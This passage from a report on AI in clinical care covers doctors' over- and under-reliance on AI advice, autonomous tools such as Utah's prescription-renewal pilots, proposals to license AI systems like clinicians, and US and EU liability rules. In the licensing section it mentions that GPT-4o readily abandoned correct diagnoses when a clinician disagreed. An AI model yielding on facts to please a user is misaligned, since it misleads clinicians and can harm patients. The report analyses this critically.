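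Every group in the trial had AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. But neither training nor freedom to ignore the system was enough to protect them from flawed advice.

### Why clinicians reject correct advice

A joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Aversion gets less attention, perhaps because it involves no dramatic software error. But in the kidney trial, doctors failed to fix about half of the errors that GPT-5's suggestion would have corrected. *Enhancing physicians' radiology diagnostics of COVID-19's effects on lung health* found a milder version of this problem. An algorithm had 39.5% less error than physicians in judging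 the severity of lung disease. With its help, physicians reduced their error by almost 30%, about three-quarters of the possible benefit.

It is less clear why clinicians reject AI advice than how often they do, because most studies count rejections without recording the reasons. The simplest explanation is that the clinician never reads the advice. About 30% of the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did not consult the recommendations, and some of the physicians who wrote management plans with access to AI didn't use it either. Changing the order of work would help here only if the AI's answer appeared automatically.

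Clinicians may also give their own opinion too much weight, as the Stanford radiologists seem to have done. A clinician who overestimates her accuracy will think she is right in most disagreements, so she will reject good advice even if she doesn't dislike software.

Doctors may also keep a wrong answer because they have already committed to it, but the evidence for this is mixed. The kidney doctors and the endocrinologists in the serial group all answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The kidney doctors, mostly specialists in the field, often kept their wrong answers. The endocrinologists, all junior, ended up wrong on only 4 to 10 of the 47 cases that PULSE got right. Seniority may explain this better than the order of work does.

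Some rejections of an AI tool's advice are reasonable. The clinician may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, or she may have learned from experience that a particular alarm is usually false. A log of overrides doesn't show which ones were reasonable, so a hospital that wants to reduce overrides should ask for a short reason with each.

### Committing to a view before seeing the answer

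Having clinicians write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's output is an easy and popular safeguard, but it has not produced higher scores in the trials. Everett and colleagues' clinician-first group did no better than the AI-first group, and possibly worse. In the endocrinology study, specialists who had first written down a diagnosis still went on to share nearly all of PULSE's errors.

Having the clinician answer first is still worthwhile in many cases because it leaves a record of what she thought without help. The hospital can then count how often she changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the AI's answer, and how often she does the reverse. If the AI goes first, the hospital sees only her final answer and can't tell whether she reached it herself or copied the AI. In an emergency the record isn't worth the delay, so the hospital could collect it on a sample of less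 urgent cases.

### Giving reasons that a clinician can check

The evidence for AI explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a better result, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive would appear helpful in such a test even if it did harm whenever the advice was wrong.

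*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify. So a tool's reasons are probably more useful the faster a clinician can check them against the facts. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4's output described a patient as having a fever, and one doctor objected that the case didn't mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual definition of a fever, and GPT-4's reply withdrew the claim. A doctor looking at a heatmap over a lung has no comparably definite fact to check.

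A hospital could require a system to link each reason to its source in the patient's record. The links would expose an invented fever, but not an omitted operation or a bad conclusion drawn from correct facts. Written reasons can still help, as step-by-step reasoning seemed to help the radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues tested.

### Warning about doubtful answers and cutting back alerts

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports the most direct test of a countermeasure. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language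 models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, since the doctors' shared training had evidently left room for improvement. But the researchers tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own could come from a gap in the medical literature, and models trained on the same literature might give it a green light.

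Such warnings only work if clinicians don't see too many of them. *Behind the mask*, an article on AI in eye care, reports that Epic's sepsis model produced 6,971 alerts, of which 843 (12%) were correct, and missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. A nurse who ignored every alert would have been right about seven times out of eight, so it is hard to blame her for also ignoring the correct ones.

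Raising the threshold would remove some of the 6,128 false alerts, but also some of the 843 correct ones. If it removed half of the false alerts and a tenth of the correct ones, about one alert in five would be right, and 84 more patients would go without a warning. These counts don't measure clinicians' behaviour, so they can't show that nurses would respond better to a shorter list. Wrong alerts can also cause mistakes as well as waste time. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

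### Training, accountability and time

Training is the usual response to misuse of a tool, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still lost many points when the advice was wrong. They might have lost more without it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 licensed doctors in its randomised trial of language models had been through AI training. After comparing recent trials, Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that language models may help more when doctors have training or a structured way of working with them. That is plausible, but differences between separate trials are weak evidence for it.

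Feedback on a clinician's own cases may be more useful than general lessons about AI. In the 2026 replication of the Stanford experiment, radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from a tool. A department could build that awareness by reviewing a dozen resolved disagreements each month, including those in which the clinician wrongly overrode the tool.

According to RSNA, Dratsch recommends showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its conclusions, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Neither probabilities nor payment for accuracy made a significant difference to the Stanford radiologists. Accountability might work differently from payment, but a clinician can hardly be held accountable for a review she had no time to do.

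Time may therefore matter more than training, but the evidence is indirect. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* tested explanations of a predictive model on clinicians and found signs that some had rushed through the questionnaire. Its researchers argue that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model and come to trust it. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes per case, without patients waiting or phone calls interrupting them. The 92-second difference between the two orders in the stricter analysis would add up to about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such patients.

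Few hospitals could set aside that much time for every doctor, so the time should go where it is most likely to change a decision. In the endocrinology study, the senior specialist averaged 446 seconds per case when working unaided, and the residents averaged 254. The senior and junior specialists took longer over harder cases, but the residents showed no clear sign of doing so. A hospital could reserve extra minutes for disagreements and for decisions that are hard to reverse, and have a senior colleague available for junior doctors to call about them. If it can't spare even that, it should assess the risks as if the AI were working almost autonomously.

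## Deciding when an AI tool may act without clinician review

If clinicians have no time to review an AI tool's answers properly, a hospital can give the tool less to do or let it act alone on some tasks. People usually defend autonomous use as a way to save money or to reach patients who have no doctor. An essay published in August 2026 makes the stronger claim that AI tools acting alone will soon give patients better care than doctors using AI tools.

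### The argument for AI alone

The essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, chief executive of the virtual primary care company Curai Health; and his father, Vinod Khosla, who has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Both Khoslas stand to gain from autonomous care, which is a reason to check how they chose their evidence.

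Their first premise is that generative systems already match or beat physicians at five tasks: drawing out the relevant information, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Their second is that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person makes results worse. They conclude that AI alone is likely to give better care at these tasks than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI. According to Medical Economics, they expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and for physical procedures such as surgery.

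### How good the evidence on the five tasks is

The table shows some of the results they cite, as Medical Economics and epocrates report them.

| Task | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Favourable ratings in 159 simulated consultations (AMIE) | 85% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis first, 377 complex cases (o3); physicians saw 302 of them | 60% | 15.9% |
| Treatment | Appropriate treatment in the same simulated consultations (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
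| Chronic disease | Median days to reach the right insulin dose | 15 | More than 56 |

Only the insulin result in this table comes from treating real patients, and that system adjusted the dose of a single drug. For choosing tests, the essay relies on Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which was compared with physicians who couldn't look anything up. Eric Topol objected that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel largely accepts this. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), he says that few such studies exist because nobody has settled how to regulate autonomous care, who is liable for it or how to pay for it. He may be right, but without those studies the first premise is still a forecast for most of the five tasks. When AMIE interviewed real patients in Boston, it diagnosed them well, but doctors' plans were more practical.

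The essay also treats unfavourable studies differently from favourable ones. epocrates notes that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay relies on results from GPT-4, which is also outdated. This is partly reasonable, since newer models can probably match an old model's successes and may not repeat its failures. But a model is usually out of date by the time a study of it appears in print, so the same reasoning could exclude almost any negative result.

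### Whether a reviewing physician makes things worse

The essay supports its second premise with the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI that was better than they were did worse, on average, than the AI alone. It adds that experts are especially prone to reject advice from algorithms, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it. It also cites chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. However, chess differs from medicine because a chess program always has the full position, while a medical record may omit facts such as a knee operation.

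Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. In 10,000 cases, for example, such a system makes ten errors. A physician who corrects eight of them but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct answers adds about 100 new errors. If the system were right only 90% of the time, it would make 1,000 errors. The same rate of wrong overrides would add 90 more, so the physician would reduce the total by correcting just one in ten of the system's errors.

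No generative system in the diagnostic trials came close to 99.9% accuracy. At the accuracy these systems reached, review can help or harm, depending on how well clinicians choose which answers to change. The premise also concerns only reviews in which the clinician may replace any answer. A hospital could instead let clinicians stop a dangerous order but require a colleague's agreement before they substitute their own.

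### What the critics add

The conclusion is about the best care, but most of the evidence measures only how well tasks are done. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that hospitals often improved on measurable steps without patients getting better. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which better treatment plans did not reduce treatment failure. The same objection applies equally to many claims in favor of physicians working with AI, which rest on the same kinds of measure.

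In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Neither remark is evidence that patients do better with a physician in charge, and the association has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. But the framework it published that week with the Digital Medicine Society includes work missing from the five tasks, such as weighing competing risks against a patient's own goals.

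Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay criticises, expects AI-aided physicians to remain the highest tier of care and AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". Even if he is right about the ranking, autonomous care could still be worth having, because a patient who would otherwise wait two months for an appointment has to compare the AI with the wait. Emanuel also points out that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, so nobody can say what error rate an autonomous system has to beat.

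Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, finds the essay's central claim plausible and notes that many *JAMA* authors profit from what they recommend. But he sees little use in arguing about what AI will do someday, because doctors need to know what to do in clinic tomorrow. The tools that already work alone are a better guide for that.

### Eye screening and other tools that act alone

The best-established example in the United States is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a predictive tool that reads photographs of the retina taken in a primary care office. If the photographs are clear enough, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. The study behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care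 sites. The tool flagged about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. Its maker has said that it accepts liability for the tool's errors when clinics use it as directed.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a tool with those figures refers 87 of them and 90 healthy people. The specialist's examination corrects the 90 false alarms. The 13 patients the tool misses get a negative result, and nobody examines their eyes again until the next screening. Because retinopathy usually worsens slowly, that screening will often catch it in time, but a patient who never returns, or whose disease is already advanced, may lose sight.

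European products work similarly. Oxipit's ChestLink, which gained European certification in 2022, can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist and passes on any that might be abnormal. Skin Analytics' DERM can discharge patients whose skin lesions look harmless and sends the rest to a dermatologist. Each tool can act alone only to decide that a patient needs nothing more for now, so its uncorrected errors are failures to refer patients who needed more care. Auditing the referred patients won't reveal these errors, so a clinic also has to follow up some of the patients the tool cleared.

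According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Medicare has proposed a separate payment category from 2027 for 21 software services, including AI that reads retinal images for diabetic retinopathy. The law firm warns that paying a fee for each use could increase use and spending without a clear benefit, because each extra reading costs the maker almost nothing.

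### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah went beyond screening in January 2026, when it announced that it would let a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules during the pilot. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how a renewal works. The system verifies the patient's identity and that she is in Utah, and then a chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in health and whether she takes the drug as directed. If the system finds no warning sign or drug interaction, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy for a $4 fee. Otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

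In Utah, Doctronic's AI system may renew a drug only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system can renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs.

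So far the system has not worked autonomously, although news reports often say it does. The agreement has three phases, and in the first a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Accounts differ on whether this requirement covers the first 250 patients or the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much larger number. Physicians would later check only a sample. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says that a doctor still had to approve each renewal.

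Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the system and the physician would both approve about 655 renewals, the system would grant another 65 for which the physician wanted more information, and 87 escalations would be overly cautious.

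Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure: after a second physician looked at the disputed renewals, at least one of the two had approved in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the refusals, so this review could only raise the figure. A second review of the approvals might have reversed some of those too. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the system had collected, so they could not notice a new kidney problem if the chatbot never asked about it and the patient never mentioned it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did consider whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

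The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a company study impressed Utah officials. In that study, the system's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99% of cases. Those were urgent-care cases, in which a patient has a new complaint, so they provide little evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

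About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence on benefits.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in April the board asked the state to suspend the program, because a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient. The state refused but later dropped two drugs from the pilot's list. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of scope creep, in which a vendor changes or extends a tool after approval with less scrutiny than the original received.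 Doctronic's founders already hope to add injectable drugs, and one said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. One company will refill prescriptions, and another will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its app issues first prescriptions. It scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. After that, they check at least 10% each month.

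The state seems to have learned from the dispute. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the new refill pilot also has outside evaluators, closer links to health records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky.

The standards for moving to less review still look arbitrary. Nolla needs 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and must not miss any patient it should have referred to a physician. Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs under another Utah agreement, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% is below all three agreement thresholds, and its 97% meets only Nolla's.

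### An AI interview followed by a physician's approval

A clinic can also let the system talk to patients alone while a physician keeps control of the advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history in a typed chat but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient. A second program screens every message for such advice before the patient sees it. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews these alongside the transcript at a time she chooses, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

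Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and other physicians graded the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
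|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Review improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took a physician about 40% less time than a full typed consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the last row gives Emanuel and his co-authors some support, because physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Review helped more often when a clinician wrote the first draft, and the clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate to begin with.

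That result concerns diagnoses only. The reviewers' edits did less damage to the treatment plans, and they often added an instruction to send the patient for more urgent care, which can matter more than the order of a list of diagnoses. Review also couldn't fill gaps in the interview. g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though that was more than either group of clinicians covered. A physician who reads the transcript later can't tell how the patient would have answered the missing questions. She would have to use the follow-up option to find out, but reviewers approved the message instead in 56 of the 60 scenarios.

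The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by typing or withhold possible diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Even so, the design has an advantage over Utah's because the clinician can see the whole conversation and must approve any advice before the patient receives it. However, every patient still needs a physician's time.

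### Licensing a system like a clinician

Before a hospital lets AI tools act without clinician review, someone must decide which tools are good enough. The FDA has mostly cleared tools for narrow, well-defined tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Stern and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is hard to apply when one model can answer questions in every specialty, and suggests licensing such models the way states license doctors.

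Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will give the best care, but both want a formal route for it. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians:

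1. The system has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
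4. The licence expires after a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

Under Bergman's proposal, a new federal office would certify systems and collect fees from developers, and its decisions would bind the states. His main reason for letting AI act without clinician review is the shortage of doctors. He argues that AI assistance can save existing clinicians only so much time, whereas a system that handles a defined part of care alone adds capacity.

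The exam is the weakest step. It works for people partly because someone who passes usually has other abilities that it doesn't test, and this may not be true of a model. Medscape's *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes a researcher named McCoy, who uses the term "fragile frontier" for the way a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. GPT-4o, for instance, readily gave up correct diagnoses when a clinician disagreed, which no multiple-choice exam would have revealed. The supervised period is a better test, but only for the version of the model that went through it. An update can suddenly change a model's behaviour, so a licence would need to specify which updates require a new trial.

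Suspending an AI system's licence could also disrupt care more than suspending one doctor's, because the doctor's colleagues can see her patients. If a regulator suspended a system that runs 200 rural clinics, all of them would lose their main source of care on the same day.

Others worry about who would write the rules. Bressman warns against letting developers set the terms, and GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI companies are lobbying for a single national licence. Some proposals for state laws are more permissive. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider, and Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human clinicians. By contrast, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title,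 according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Quarles, a law firm, also asks whether a prescription that an AI renewed in Utah is valid at a pharmacy in another state.

### Conditions for acting alone

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a licensing law to decide which tasks are suitable for an AI tool to do without clinician review. Each task should answer a question narrow enough to test in advance, such as whether a person needs to see an eye specialist within a year. Someone can check that answer, and a clinic can collect thousands of examples. A question as broad as what is wrong with a patient covers too many diseases for any test to sample properly, even if the system answers it well on average.

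The hospital also needs to know how often the tool is wrong on its own patients, but small pilots can't establish the rate of rare, serious errors. If physicians review 250 cases and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Rules about missed warning signs are even harder to verify. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients should go to a physician and the app catches all five, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%. Later spot checks can't make up for this, because they can easily miss rare errors too. If a tool makes five serious errors in 1,000 cases and a physician checks a random 10%, she has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

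An AI tool needs a safe default for cases where it is unsure. This is simple in eye screening, because a patient whose photograph is blurred can see a specialist. Refusing to renew a prescription isn't always safe, since a patient who runs out of her blood pressure drug may have a stroke. For many drugs, a better default would be a short supply and a call from a clinician within days. If a drug can do serious harm within days, there is no safe default, so a clinician should decide each renewal.

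Any harm should also be slow or mild enough for someone to notice and reverse it. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, and the patient can stop using it. But a missed clot could kill the woman with chest pain before anyone audits her case, so a tool should not send her home without clinician review, however accurate it is on average.

Finally, patients need a way to reach a clinician who has time for them. Legion's system must transfer anyone who asks for a person, and Nolla's patients can message a physician at any point. The hospital needs enough clinicians to handle the cases the tool will pass on. At Doctronic's rate of 28%, 2,800 of every 10,000 renewal requests would go to a clinician.

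## Settling who answers for an error

A hospital that meets all of these conditions will still injure some patients, because no clinician or tool is right every time. Someone then has to answer for the injury, which can mean taking the blame, paying compensation, or making sure it doesn't happen again.

### Blame, payment and repair

Suppose an emergency department sends the woman with chest pain home with an untreated clot in her lung. Two days later she collapses. She survives, but her heart never fully recovers.

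Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. A radiologist who misses a faint clot deserves some blame after skimming the scan to get home early, but little or none after reading it carefully. Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm, and even someone who did nothing wrong can be liable. A hospital usually has to pay for an employee's careless reading even if its managers ran the department well. The duty to prevent a recurrence belongs to whoever can change the conditions that led to the error, such as the maker who can retrain the tool or the manager who sets the number of scans per shift.

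The party that compensates a patient for an error can easily be different from the one that can fix its cause. If a software update made an AI tool worse at finding small clots, a patient whose clot was missed may sue the radiologist who trusted the tool, but only the maker can repair the update. A payment from the radiologist's insurer would compensate this patient but would not help patients at other hospitals with the same software.

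### Negligence and defective products

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence normally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what that is. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove negligence, since a competent radiologist can miss a faint clot.

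A claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is obvious. Suppose prompt treatment would have spared 40 of every 100 such patients the lasting damage. Under the usual American rule, the woman has to show that treatment would more likely than not have helped her, and a 40% chance is too low. Some states let her claim for losing that chance.

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and also for its own, for example if it never checked the tool or gave radiologists too little time. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

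Product liability concerns the tool rather than the clinician's conduct. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In theory, the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but an American patient who challenges a product's design often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which comes close to proving carelessness.

Software that catches 90 of every 100 clots misses 10 even when it works as its maker described. Whether such a miss can count as a defect is unsettled in both American and European law.

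### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to check

The FDA doesn't decide who pays for an injury, but it does decide which tools it supervises as medical devices. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January, the agency explains which software for clinicians falls outside its supervision. Such software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
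2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers name the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. In one example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases but doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses or what influenced each recommendation, so the FDA would regulate it as a device. A language model's fluent account of its reasons would therefore not be enough, because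 the clinician also needs to know how well the system performed on patients like hers.

The FDA has become more lenient about single diagnoses. Software that gives one specific answer still formally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements. A system that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may therefore give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

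The FDA does not extend this leniency to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. It considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in such cases, so the software fails the fourth criterion. The table pairs some of the agency's examples.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA supervises as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours from the same facts |
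| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |

Software that reads the woman's CT scan is clearly a device. A generative system that works from her typed history is harder to classify, but the FDA would probably consider a suspected lung clot in an emergency department urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

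The guidance isn't binding, but makers have an incentive to follow it. To stay outside FDA supervision, a maker has to intend for clinicians to rely on their own judgment. If a clinician then follows a wrong recommendation, the maker can argue in court that she was supposed to check it.

Some states regulate the clinician directly. Under Senate Bill 1188, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell patients about its use and follow the state medical board's standards in reviewing all records created with it. These duties took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* adds that violations can lead to fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licence. Reviewing records is less than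 repeating the diagnosis, so a doctor could check that a note accurately reports the tool's conclusion without checking whether the conclusion is right.

### The European rules and their dates

In the European Union, each country's law governs most claims against clinicians and hospitals. The European Commission proposed common rules for negligence claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The rules on makers' liability are more uniform and are about to become stricter.

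The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

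The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the law's purpose, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers and cover software that customers use over the internet. They exclude information itself, which could matter a good deal for generative systems.

A hospital isn't normally a manufacturer, but the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service faces the same liability. A hospital may therefore be liable as a manufacturer if it trains its own clot detector or alters a purchased one in a way that creates a new risk.

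The start date may leave many patients under older rules for years, because a tool on the market before 9 December isn't covered by the directive unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product. Each country also has to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from about August 2026, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

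According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under *Article 26*, hospitals and other organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend a system that they have reason to think is dangerous.

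None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Most high-risk medical devices are in the second group.

The duties could also shrink before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate product rules offering equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

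### The tool flagged the clot and the radiologist dismissed it

In this version of the woman's case, software marks a possible clot on her CT scan. The radiologist looks at the spot, decides it is a blur caused by breathing, and reports the scan as clear.

In the United States, the radiologist is the obvious person to sue. The patient's lawyer will argue that a competent radiologist would have recognised the clot once the software flagged it. But if two flags in three are false, a competent radiologist will dismiss many of them, and some dismissals will be wrong. The hospital pays if it employs the radiologist. It may also be negligent if it knew that constant false alarms had led staff to ignore the tool. The maker has the best defence because its software found the clot, though the patient might argue that the display hid the mark or that the false alarms made the tool useless.

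Liability is similar in Europe. The radiologist, or in many public systems the hospital, is liable under national law, and the new directive adds little to the case against a maker whose product worked. Neither American nor European courts have settled how much weight to give a flag from a tool with a known rate of false alarms.

### The tool missed the clot and the radiologist agreed

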